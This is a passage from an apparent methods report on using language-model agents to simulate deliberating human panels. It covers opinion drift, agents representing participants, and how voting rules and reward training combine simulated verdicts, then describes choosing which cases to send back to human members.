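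The simulated debates looked like lively deliberation. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides. Two other language models rated 70% of statements in the first round of GPT-6-sol's debates, and 94% in the third, as responding to a specific earlier point.

But the agents changed sides almost as often without a debate. In a control called the sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier statements, and 39% to 44% still changed sides. The groups' final positions were also nearly the same. On a housing question, an average of 5.70 of GPT-6-sol's six agents supported easier loans after a debate, compared with 5.55 after monologues. Other agents' arguments did have some effect, mainly on whether environmental policy should put stronger penalties or voluntary efforts first, the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas. On that question, an average of 2.50 agents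 favored penalties after a debate, compared with 1.95 after monologues.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem, because debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high for justification, respect and responsiveness as those in which 47% of agents did. Developers who simulate discussions should therefore always run the monologue control and count only the difference between the two conditions as an effect of discussion.

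### Drift toward the model's own stance

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and two smaller models play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used a third agent, told only that it was an American, to show the model's default stance. During the debate, the partisans' ratings of how serious each problem was moved toward that default, even when the third agent was absent.

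The drift also occurred when two Republican agents talked to each other, making them more moderate. In contrast, discussion among like-minded people made them more polarized in a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

An experiment supported the explanation that the drift came from the underlying model. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral, one of the smaller models, on 2,000 answers it had generated in the role of a Republican. When they repeated the debates with the original personas, the agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before.

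The newer Korean debates show a similar pull. On six of seven questions, groups ended at similar positions whether all, half or none of their six agents had started on a given side. But asking the model for its opinion doesn't always reveal where a debate will end. Without a persona, GPT-4.1-mini never chose easier housing loans, but about four of its six agents supported them after a debate.

The drift makes more sense given that an agent has no memory outside its prompt. The prompt for the first statement contained the persona and the question but not the agent's earlier survey answer, so the model generated a position from scratch. When the persona had little bearing on the question, the model's training probably determined the answer.

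Reminding the agents of their positions had the opposite effect. When the first prompt included one line stating which side the agent supported, the share that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less with GPT-6-sol and GPT-4.1-mini, and to between 5% and 27% with the other models. The agents' own statements seem to keep them from changing sides. In one test, hiding an agent's earlier statements when it was surveyed on its position raised the share that changed sides from 0% to 47%, while hiding the statements of another agent on the same side made no difference. The agents may be staying consistent with their earlier statements because language models tend to continue a text consistently, or they may be treating the reminder as an instruction. Jang and colleagues did not determine which explanation is right.

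Real panel members usually start with a view but can still be persuaded, which is difficult to simulate. An agent without a stated position may drift for reasons unrelated to the discussion, and an agent with one may be nearly impossible to persuade.

### The Shin-Kori reactor poll

In 2017, South Korea convened a citizens' panel on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organizers surveyed the members before they received any information, after they studied the arguments, and after three days of discussion. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey and matched these agents to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona contained only the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six.

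The table shows the percentage who supported resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
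| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority against it, including two that had started with large majorities in favor. Debates and monologues again ended within 9 points of each other.

The panel's figures look stable partly because they leave out undecided members, who made up 35.8% of the panel at first and 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The main change was that undecided members made up their minds, splitting in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. When agents could also reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so before receiving information and between 0% and 27% did so after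 the debate, depending on the model.

Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, with 43% to 54% in favor of resuming construction, mostly because the agents took whichever side they were told. The models had also memorized the real panel's recommendation to resume construction, which might have helped them match its result. When the researchers gave the reactors a fictional name, no simulation came more than 2 points closer to the panel's result, and three moved further away.

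Another test gave each agent the same argument against its position but varied how the source was labeled. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was presented as their own last statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. The test did not include people, who may also discount what other participants say. But a simulation in which agents discount one another's arguments this heavily is a poor tool for studying how a dissenter might persuade a panel.

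Other simulated panels may not fail in the same way. The personas contained nothing about energy, risk or any past opinion, so twins with 200 recorded verdicts might start closer to their members' views. The agents also had only three short rounds, while the human participants had three days with experts, question sessions and moderators. The two summaries that the agents read were only about 340 Korean characters each, so some of the difference after the information stage may come from the material. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody could check whether any agent changed its mind when its respondent did. A developer with a panel can run that stricter test if the members judge the same cases before and after discussion.

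### Agents trained to speak for participants

Training on real discussions may work better than prompting. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used records from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to agree on. In 1,662 sessions, groups of three to five people in the UK wrote opinions on a political question. The mediator drafted a statement, each person criticized it in writing, and the mediator revised it.

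Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write the criticism a particular participant would have written, given the question, the draft and that person's opinion. They tested the models on 462 people and 330 sessions held out of training. In one example, a participant accepted a tax on wealth but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters, produced a criticism making the same point.

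They judged an agent by outcomes rather than wording. It represented a person well if the procedure led, on average, to results worth as much to the participants as if the person had taken part. The fine-tuned models did well by this standard. Replacing one person's criticism, or everyone's, with theirs caused little or no loss in the participants' predicted agreement with the final statement, while models without fine-tuning caused a significant loss.

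An advantage of judging agents by outcomes is that they needn't copy a person's spelling or phrasing. But, as shuffling the verdicts among members showed, agents can produce the right outcome while representing individuals badly. In the experiment, replacing a single participant with even a poor model made fairly little difference, because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. In theory, Jarrett and colleagues guard against this by considering the worst result over a range of procedures, but the experiment used only one mediator.

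People in the experiment also still wrote their own opinions, which was the most informative step. A model trained to predict agreement, not the participants, scored the final statements. The study is therefore encouraging evidence that an agent can take a person's stated opinion one step further, but it doesn't show that an agent can deliberate without a stated opinion to start from.

### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

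*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where each user has an agent that deliberates for them. The agent interviews the user, stores what it learns in a text file, and then joins deliberations at regular intervals without asking the user first. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks statements that the whole group might accept. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email asks them to review one of its actions.

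The opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where identical texts score 1) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same phrase. Agents with longer records of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which fits the idea that the model fills gaps with its own stance. The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes just 33 opinions based on topic interviews and because similar opinions may sometimes be accurate.

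Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system ever revised one, which is worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch mistakes. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The site also cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind. When a correction does update the agent's stored record, the opinions the agent has already submitted in similar deliberations stay the same.

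### What gives an agent influence

When agents negotiate for people, how they argue can matter as well as what their users want. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured this in 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each, five agents representing simulated people discussed how to divide a budget among four AI policy priorities, and another agent wrote the final budget.

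The measure of influence was the similarity between a person's preferred budget and the final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities).

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group divides it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Influence also depended on the language model, with Claude-Opus-5 the most influential of five and Mistral-Large the least. Instructions to argue with logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference to influence.

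In a repeat of the experiment with five Gemini models, final budgets were 6.2 points closer to a person's preferences when that person's agent took part. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. If that rate holds, writing 100 words per message instead of 5 adds about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from being represented at all. Speaking last instead of first added about 1.8 points.

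On a panel, two members with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because one gave their agent more forceful instructions. A developer can reduce the problem by using the same language model for every agent, fixing the message length and rotating the order of speaking. Members could still tell their agents to refuse every compromise.

### How people rated being represented

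Anthis and colleagues also asked 746 people in the US to try three procedures in random order. One was a direct discussion, in which the person debated with four AI agents. In the represented version, an agent interviewed the person and then joined the debate in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget without debate.

On average, people preferred direct discussion to representation, and representation to the single AI. The study reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The percentages come from dividing one difference in ratings by another, here in standard deviations:

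| Measure | Representation above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The 82% is based on unrounded figures, and the last two percentages come from the same division, although the study doesn't highlight them. Representation looks less impressive on those two measures. The gaps are also modest, so recovering most of one is a smaller achievement than the percentages suggest. The 68% and 82% figures don't measure how often agents argued or decided as their users would have.

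The "direct" discussions were also with AI agents, and no other people took part. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent.

Participants generally agreed that their agents represented their opinions accurately. But how accurate they thought their agents were had almost no relation to how strongly they preferred to take part themselves. Some wrote that they had no say once the interview was over, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". A more accurate agent might not satisfy people who want to be present.

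### What a member has agreed to

A member who judged 200 cases has agreed to have those verdicts counted and, if the consent form said so, to let a model predict further ones. Neither agreement allows an agent to argue, compromise or change sides in the member's name. A lawyer may privately predict what a client would accept, but needs the client's permission to settle. Similarly, a predicted verdict is the developer's claim about a member, and the developer is responsible if it is wrong, but an agent needs the member's permission to make a concession on the member's behalf.

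Old survey records cannot supply that authority. The Shin-Kori respondents answered a questionnaire in 2017, years before anyone could have asked them about language-model agents. Using their anonymous records to test a simulation, with an ethics board's approval, is very different from treating the agents' conclusions as the respondents' own. Jang and colleagues themselves argue against using simulated participants in place of a public in policy decisions.

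A developer who wants agents to deliberate for members should ask each member which subjects the agent may discuss, what it may concede and when the permission ends. Members also need to see what the agents did. Experience with Habermolt suggests that letting members make corrections isn't enough, because a member who makes none may not have looked. The developer could instead ask each member to approve or reject 20 of their agent's contributions, chosen at random. If a member rejected three, the true share of unacceptable contributions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the developer would need to ask about more before relying on the agent. The form should also let members choose between "the agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind", as Low and colleagues suggest, because only the first counts against the agent.

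### Amplifiers of members' views

The best argument for letting agents replace members in discussions is that some discussions would otherwise exclude the public. Anthis and colleagues give as examples highly technical subjects and decisions that involve confidential information. But their participants could check their agents' work on ordinary subjects, which is harder when members don't understand the subject or can't see the information. Low and colleagues warn that unfaithful agents could distort a decision while giving it the appearance of broad participation.

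Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to amplify what people contribute rather than replace them. One example is *Agora*, a teaching tool (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026). An AI interviewer talked with 90 people about the minimum wage and the hiring of foreign workers. Students then drafted policies and saw a prediction of how many of the 90 would support each draft. They could also listen to recordings of those people explaining their experiences, and compare a prediction with what the person said.

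In an experiment with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support, and the policies they wrote acknowledged more points of view. The predictions matched 82% of the interviewees' votes on two policies. The interviews had covered those same subjects, so this figure is weaker evidence of how accurate the predictions were for the students' new drafts.

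A panel could use agents in a similar way. Before members discuss a case, agents could collect the arguments that members have already made about related cases and suggest others that nobody has raised. The members would then discuss the case and judge it themselves, and the developer would train on those verdicts. One model's arguments could still push the whole panel in the same direction. In the budget study, people changed their own allocations by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, almost as much as the 15.4 points after they took part directly. To measure the effect of the agents' arguments, the developer can give them to a random half of the discussion groups and compare the two halves' verdicts.

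## Combining simulated verdicts into one decision

Whether a model predicts first views or views after discussion, the developer has many predicted verdicts on each case and usually needs to combine them into a single label or reward. The simulated panelists whose verdicts are combined form a *simulated jury*. The developer has to choose the jurors, how much weight each juror's vote gets and the rule for counting votes. Any of these choices can change the outcome, even when every prediction is right.

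### Who sits on the jury

The simplest jury includes every panel member once, which works well if the panel resembles the public. If it doesn't, the developer can weight the members' votes to match the public. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the public but only 4 of the panel's 100 members. Each of the four then needs 5 votes, and each of the others needs about 0.83. Weighting makes the jury less informative. Its effective size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here equals that of about 60 equally weighted members. A wrong prediction about one older member would also change five votes.

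A developer may instead want to give extra seats to the people a decision affects. In the jury-learning experiment by Gordon and colleagues, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original annotators' share of non-White people and 31.5 times their share of non-binary people. Ten of the 16 moderators said they prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

The seats can also depend on the case. For example, a developer could keep six of 12 seats fixed and fill the rest with women when a comment concerns harassment of women. The people a comment targets may understand it better than others, but somebody has to decide who they are. For the prompt about polygyny in Senegal, they could be women, Muslims or Senegalese people, and each choice might produce a different verdict. Gordon and colleagues therefore urge organizations to publish the composition of their juries.

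They also propose measuring how much a jury's composition matters by searching for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. Suppose six jurors from one group rate a comment 0.6 on average, six from another rate it 1.3, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. The jury's average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.01, and the comment comes down.

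### Repeated sampling and the median jury

If the developer specifies a jury by group, many different people could fill the seats. Jury learning therefore draws 100 juries that fit the specification, predicts every juror's rating, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, a procedure called *median of means*.

The median limits the damage from a few bad predictions. If the model overestimates one juror's rating by 3 points, the average rises by 0.25 only in the 12-person juries that include that juror. The procedure does not help when the model makes the same mistake about everyone. If every prediction is 0.3 too low, all 100 averages and their median are also 0.3 too low.

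Averaging also cancels some of the errors in individual predictions. Gordon and colleagues tested this on 550 comments that ten people had rated. The predicted average differed from the real one by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a shared model and 0.61 for individual predictions.

The system also reports the share of sampled juries that agree, such as 85% for "toxic". This share shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn, not how divided people are. If 60% of a large group would call a comment toxic, about 67% of 12-person juries would have a majority for "toxic". With 100-person juries, the share would be about 97%, though the group is just as divided.

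### One set of ballots and three winners

With two options, the common voting rules all follow the majority. With three or more, they can disagree. Suppose 100 simulated jurors rank responses A, B and C as follows:

- 40 rank A over B over C.
- 35 rank C over B over A.
- 25 rank B over C over A.

The table shows the winner under four rules, and the smallest number of wrongly predicted ballots that could produce a different winner.

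| Rule | How it works | Result | Wrong ballots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The most first choices wins | A, with 40 | 3 |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the response with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots to the next choice, and repeat | C beats A, 60 to 40, after B goes out | 6 |
| Borda | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | B, with 125 points to 95 for C and 80 for A | 11 |
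| Copeland | The most head-to-head majorities wins | B, which beats A 60 to 40 and C 65 to 35 | 11 |

A wins under plurality, although 60 jurors rank it last, because those jurors split their first choices between B and C. Instant runoff avoids this problem but eliminates B, which would beat either A or C head to head.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 6 of the 35 jurors who favor C rank B over C over A. B then has 31 first choices and C has 29, so instant runoff eliminates C and B beats A, 60 to 40. The instant-runoff winner changes from C to B, while the other three rules give the same results. Six wrong ballots are few compared with the error rate of the personal reward model LoRe, which got 29% of choices wrong on the PRISM conversations. However, errors in both directions partly cancel. If the model swapped B and C on a tenth of the ballots in each of the two smaller groups, C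 would still lead B by about 34 first choices to 26. A consistent bias toward B, perhaps because B is the blander response, would be more likely to change the winner.

Freedman chose instant runoff as her main rule because adding a near-copy of a response to the list doesn't change the outcome. When the copy is eliminated, its votes pass back to the original. This matters for AI responses because language models often write several versions of the same answer.

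All four rules use only the order of each juror's scores. This avoids comparing one juror's 3 with another's, which isn't valid with Bradley-Terry scores, but it also gives a juror who barely prefers B as much weight as one who finds A intolerable.

### The voting rule inside ordinary preference training

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons is also using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. A response's Borda score here is its average win rate, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. In the example, B's score is 62.5%, C's is 47.5% and A's is 40%.

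If the model's predicted average win rate for a response is below the actual one, raising the response's score reduces the training penalty. Training therefore settles where the two rates match for every response. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the responses by their actual win rates.

For the 100 ballots, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.61 above A and C about 0.20 above A. With these scores, the model predicts that 65% of jurors prefer B to A and 60% prefer B to C. The true figures are 60% and 65%, so the first prediction is five points too high and the second is five points too low, which leaves their average correct.

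The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Even when it meets them fully, the winner may not be the response that beats every other head to head. Suppose 60 members rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, but everyone prefers B to C, so B wins with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that pooled training inherits from Borda.

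Without C among the comparisons, A would have won. The reward can depend on which responses the developer sampled, and near-copies of one answer can shift it. Members also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 had ranked C above B, A would have won with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B.

Before training, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland. A would then win in the 60-to-40 example. The survey also describes a failure that neither voting rule has. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, and Ge and colleagues constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response but the trained model scores the other higher. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability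 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitable weights on the comparisons can prevent this.

Borda also doesn't account for how much a decision matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain 10 units. The average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% vote against mentioning them. The Borda order is guaranteed to match the order by average benefit only in special cases, such as when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. In general, no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to recover average benefit.

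### Maximizing the worst-off group's reward

One alternative is to choose the response whose worst-off group does best:

maximize over responses y: min over groups g of R_g(y),

where R_g(y) is the average reward of group g. The choice depends on where each group's rewards start. Measured as a change from saying nothing, mentioning Pell Grants makes wealthy students the worst-off group, at −1, so the rule would leave the grants out. Suppose instead that the rewards measure total welfare, and that wealthy students start at 20 and poor students at 0. Mentioning the grants then raises the lowest group from 0 to 10, and the rule would include them. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so comparisons alone cannot settle which version is right.

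A developer can avoid the problem by using approval rates, which mean the same thing for every group. Suppose a panel has one group of 80 members and another of 20. Response X has 90% approval in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one, while response Y has 75% and 70%. Overall approval is 80% for X and 74% for Y. Choosing Y over X lowers overall approval by 6 points and raises the smaller group's approval by 30 points.

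The lowest group approval rate is unreliable when groups are small. If ten groups of ten members each have a true approval rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate will average about 36%. Training would then favor whichever group scored lowest by chance. The rule also gives every group on the list nearly a veto, so the developer has to justify the list.

The data must link several verdicts to the same person, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population whose members disagree with each other from one whose members are each undecided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under mild assumptions.

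Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious objective that needs no group labels. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and they ranked responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution. The training data mixed comparisons that people had judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version. Accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2% for the ordinary model and 66.2% for the cautious one. The disagreement in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would protect a minority on a panel.

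### A jury that changes with public values

In Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, Freedman combines personal reward models, a jury and a voting rule. For each request, a language model writes varied responses, the jurors' reward models rank them, and the user receives the one that wins the vote. An operator can change the jury or the voting rule without retraining the language model.

To keep up with changing values, the developer periodically recruits new jurors, who answer some of the original comparison questions, and fits only their personal weights, as with any new member. Jurors leave after a set number of rounds. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the public's is at most the sum of the error in the fitted weights, the error from sampling a limited jury, and a term for outdated jurors,

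(ω − 1)δ / 2,

where ω is the number of rounds in the window and δ is the most that public values move per round. With ω at 5 and δ at 0.02, this term is 0.04. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger and reduces the sampling error, but it also makes the jury more out of date.

Freedman tried the system on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set by hand how much weight they gave to six moral concerns, including equality, authority and purity. Juries of 30 voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

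The four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury included all three centuries. On women's rights, plurality and instant runoff most often chose a response that denied women equal rights on religious grounds, while Borda and Copeland most often chose one that would extend the vote in orderly steps to women who had worked during the war. These responses won under their respective rules in only 55% to 67% of 200 random draws of the mixed jury, so the result also depended on which jurors were drawn.

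The experiment shows that the steps work together and that the voting rule can matter more when jurors disagree. It cannot show what people in the 16th century would have chosen, because Freedman wrote their values herself. She also gave the system the six moral concerns instead of having it learn them from data. A real population might come to care about something the fixed scoring functions don't capture, and refitting the weights would miss the change. The error bound doesn't cover this, since it represents each person by the closest match the existing functions allow.

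### Predicting support for statements people haven't seen

Simulated verdicts can also guide a search for new statements that a group might accept. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 people and condensed them into five representative statements. A language model predicted how much each person would like statements they had never seen, and wrote statements meant to appeal to particular subsets of people.

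The five statements are supposed to represent people in proportion to their numbers. One basic standard for this is *justified representation*. With 100 people and five statements, each statement corresponds to 20 people, so if 20 or more people would all endorse the same statement, at least one of them must endorse something on the final list. Fish and colleagues introduced a stronger version, but any such guarantee depends on the language model's predictions and writing. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), found that GPT-4o struggled to identify groups of people with similar opinions, so the paper's system finds such a group first and asks GPT-4o only to write the group's statement.

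The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses people's written opinions to predict which draft statements they would prefer. Low and colleagues report that, in a large UK study, its statements received higher preference ratings than those of human mediators. This is good evidence that the finished statements appealed to people, but weaker evidence that the machine predicted each person's preferences correctly, because a well-written statement could win even if some of those predictions were wrong. To test the predictions, a developer should also show participants some of the rejected drafts.

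Habermolt is a website where agents deliberate for their users. When someone adds a statement, the site provisionally places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The agents can move the statement later. Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants' views and giving policymakers something they could act on.

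### When to keep the distribution of votes

Choosing a single winner makes sense when the same policy must apply to everyone, such as whether a chatbot refuses a type of request, and when the result holds under several voting rules and plausible prediction errors. Otherwise, the developer should keep the distribution of verdicts. If the training data record only which option the majority preferred, a 52-to-48 split looks the same as a 95-to-5 split.

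In their work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of reward functions that preserves the division of opinion. The system can show several responses or merge them into one, let users choose a viewpoint, or pick one at random in proportion to its support. Showing several responses suits questions about disputed policies, while letting users choose suits matters of tone. Random selection suits creative work better than safety questions, where some users would get an answer that most of the panel rejects.

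Keeping a distribution is also useful when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, different two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that no single response represents such a population well. A *maximal lottery* draws the response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat it on average. In this example, it gives each response a one-third chance. But a maximal lottery does not give minorities a proportional share. With the 40, 35 and 25 jurors above, it would always choose B, because B beats both alternatives head to head.

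The developer should store each juror's predicted probability for every comparison, along with the jury's composition and the voting rule. For 100 jurors and 100,000 comparisons, the probabilities take up only about 40 megabytes. The developer can then change the composition or the rule without rerunning the simulated panelists, and find the comparisons where a few wrong predictions would change the winner.

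## Sending cases back to the human panel

The stored probabilities also help the developer find comparisons the simulated jury is likely to get wrong, so that the members can judge those themselves. The members only have time to judge a limited number. If each of the 100 members gives another 200 verdicts, the panel adds 20,000, which is enough for all 100 to judge the same 200 comparisons, for ten to judge each of 2,000, or for one to judge each of 20,000.

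### Disagreement, inconsistency and ignorance

Suppose a model gives each of 100 members a 60% chance of approving of a response. That prediction could describe three different panels. In the first, 60 members firmly approve and 40 firmly reject. In the second, every member is torn and would approve six times out of ten. In the third, 90 members approve, and the model predicts 60% only because it has seen no similar case.

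| Source of uncertainty | How the developer can detect it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Members disagree | Members differ from each other but repeat their own verdicts on a retest | Only members changing their minds; more verdicts just measure the split better |
| A member is inconsistent | The same member gives different verdicts on a retest | Asking the member again, or allowing more time |
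| The model does not know | Predictions miss held-out verdicts on similar cases by more than inconsistency explains | More relevant data or a better model |

Better modeling clearly helps only when the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model. A better model could identify which 60 members of the divided panel approve, but the panel would be just as divided. If every member is torn, asking them again would reproduce only 52% of their first verdicts, and no model could predict those verdicts much better than that.

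A near-tie may need human verdicts even when the model is good, because a small error can change the winner. If a model predicts a 52-to-48 split and its typical error is four points, it will predict the wrong winner about 31% of the time. Asking part of the panel may not settle the matter. If 52 of the 100 members approve, a random 50 will show a majority against the response about 27% of the time and a tie another 15%. Even if all 100 vote, a second vote would reverse the majority about a quarter of the time if each member has a 10% chance of giving the opposite verdict on another day. Unless the developer has promised to follow every narrow majority, it is usually better to record the split than to ask all 100 members.

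### Why agreement among twins is weak evidence

A developer might send back only the cases on which the twins disagree and trust the rest. But twins built on one language model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two twins have a correlation of r, averaging n twins reduces error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent predictions. With 100 twins and an r of 0.3, that is about 3.3, and a million twins would hardly raise it. In Pew's survey, for example, the GPT-5.1 twins were unanimous on some questions that divided the people they stood for.

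Using several language models helps only if their errors differ. In the Shin-Kori debates, all six models ended on the opposite side from the real panel. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, cite several studies of correlated errors among language-model judges, including Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

Repeated checks can also be almost worthless. Yang and colleagues analyzed LLMBar, which compares language models' judgments with human preferences. On its adversarial cases, follow-up judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. If the first choice started with a 50% chance of being right, ten supporting judgments in a row would raise that chance only to about 51%.

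### When more checks cannot settle a label

JABER is a method for deciding what to do with a label that several judges may support because of a shared bias. It can accept the label, ask another judge to inspect it, get a replacement, pay for a more reliable judge or leave the case unresolved. To choose, it tracks the probability of each combination of two facts: whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is present.

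The combinations matter because two different ones can produce the same level of support from judges. Suppose the log-odds that a judge supports a label are 1 if the label is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and that an active bias adds 2. A correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias then both have log-odds of 1, so judges support each 73% of the time, and more inspections cannot distinguish the two explanations. If the label initially had a 60% chance of being correct and the bias had a 30% chance of being active, the probability that the label is correct should level off at 78%. A program that treated the judges as independent would become almost certain that the label was correct, even if it was wrong.

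A judge with a different source of evidence can correct an error that other judges share. Yang and colleagues tested this on 40 factual claims, giving some of the judges a background text that could be misleading. For a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, the text gave September 22, 1937, which is a day late, and two judges who read it supported the wrong label. JABER then estimated a 76% probability that this label was correct, but still consulted a third judge, which looked up the evidence independently and corrected the mistake.

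JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that assumed the judges were independent made one. A fixed rule also made none, but it cost more. The rule was to get a replacement label and call the independent judge if it differed from the original. The test is too small to show that JABER's calculations are worth doing, and the ranking of the methods changed with the penalties for errors and unresolved cases.

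The method also assumes that a correct label exists. For a value-laden case, the developer can treat the verdict the member would give as the correct label, which makes the member the independent source. Members can share biases too. If they tend to favor whichever response they see first, the developer can show the responses in random order. A shared liking for longer responses is harder to classify because it may be a careless habit or a considered preference for more explanation.

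### Choosing cases within a human budget

With a budget of 20,000 verdicts and ten members per case, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Score each of the 100,000 comparisons by how much human verdicts are likely to improve the decision.
2. Set the threshold so that the 1,600 highest-scoring comparisons go to the panel.
3. Draw another 400 at random from the 98,400 below the threshold.
4. Mix the two sets, hide the predictions from the members, and collect ten verdicts on each comparison.
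5. Use the verdicts to correct the models, then score the remaining comparisons again.

One possible score is the expected regret, where regret is the extra share of members whom a wrong decision overrules. If the predicted majority is z typical errors away from a tie, and the typical error is σ, then

expected regret = 2σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. A predicted 52-to-48 split with a typical error of 4 points has an expected regret of 1.6 points. A predicted 70-to-30 split on an unfamiliar topic, with a typical error of 20 points, has an expected regret of 3.3. The apparently safer case is therefore a better use of the panel's time. A score based only on closeness to a tie would choose the other one.

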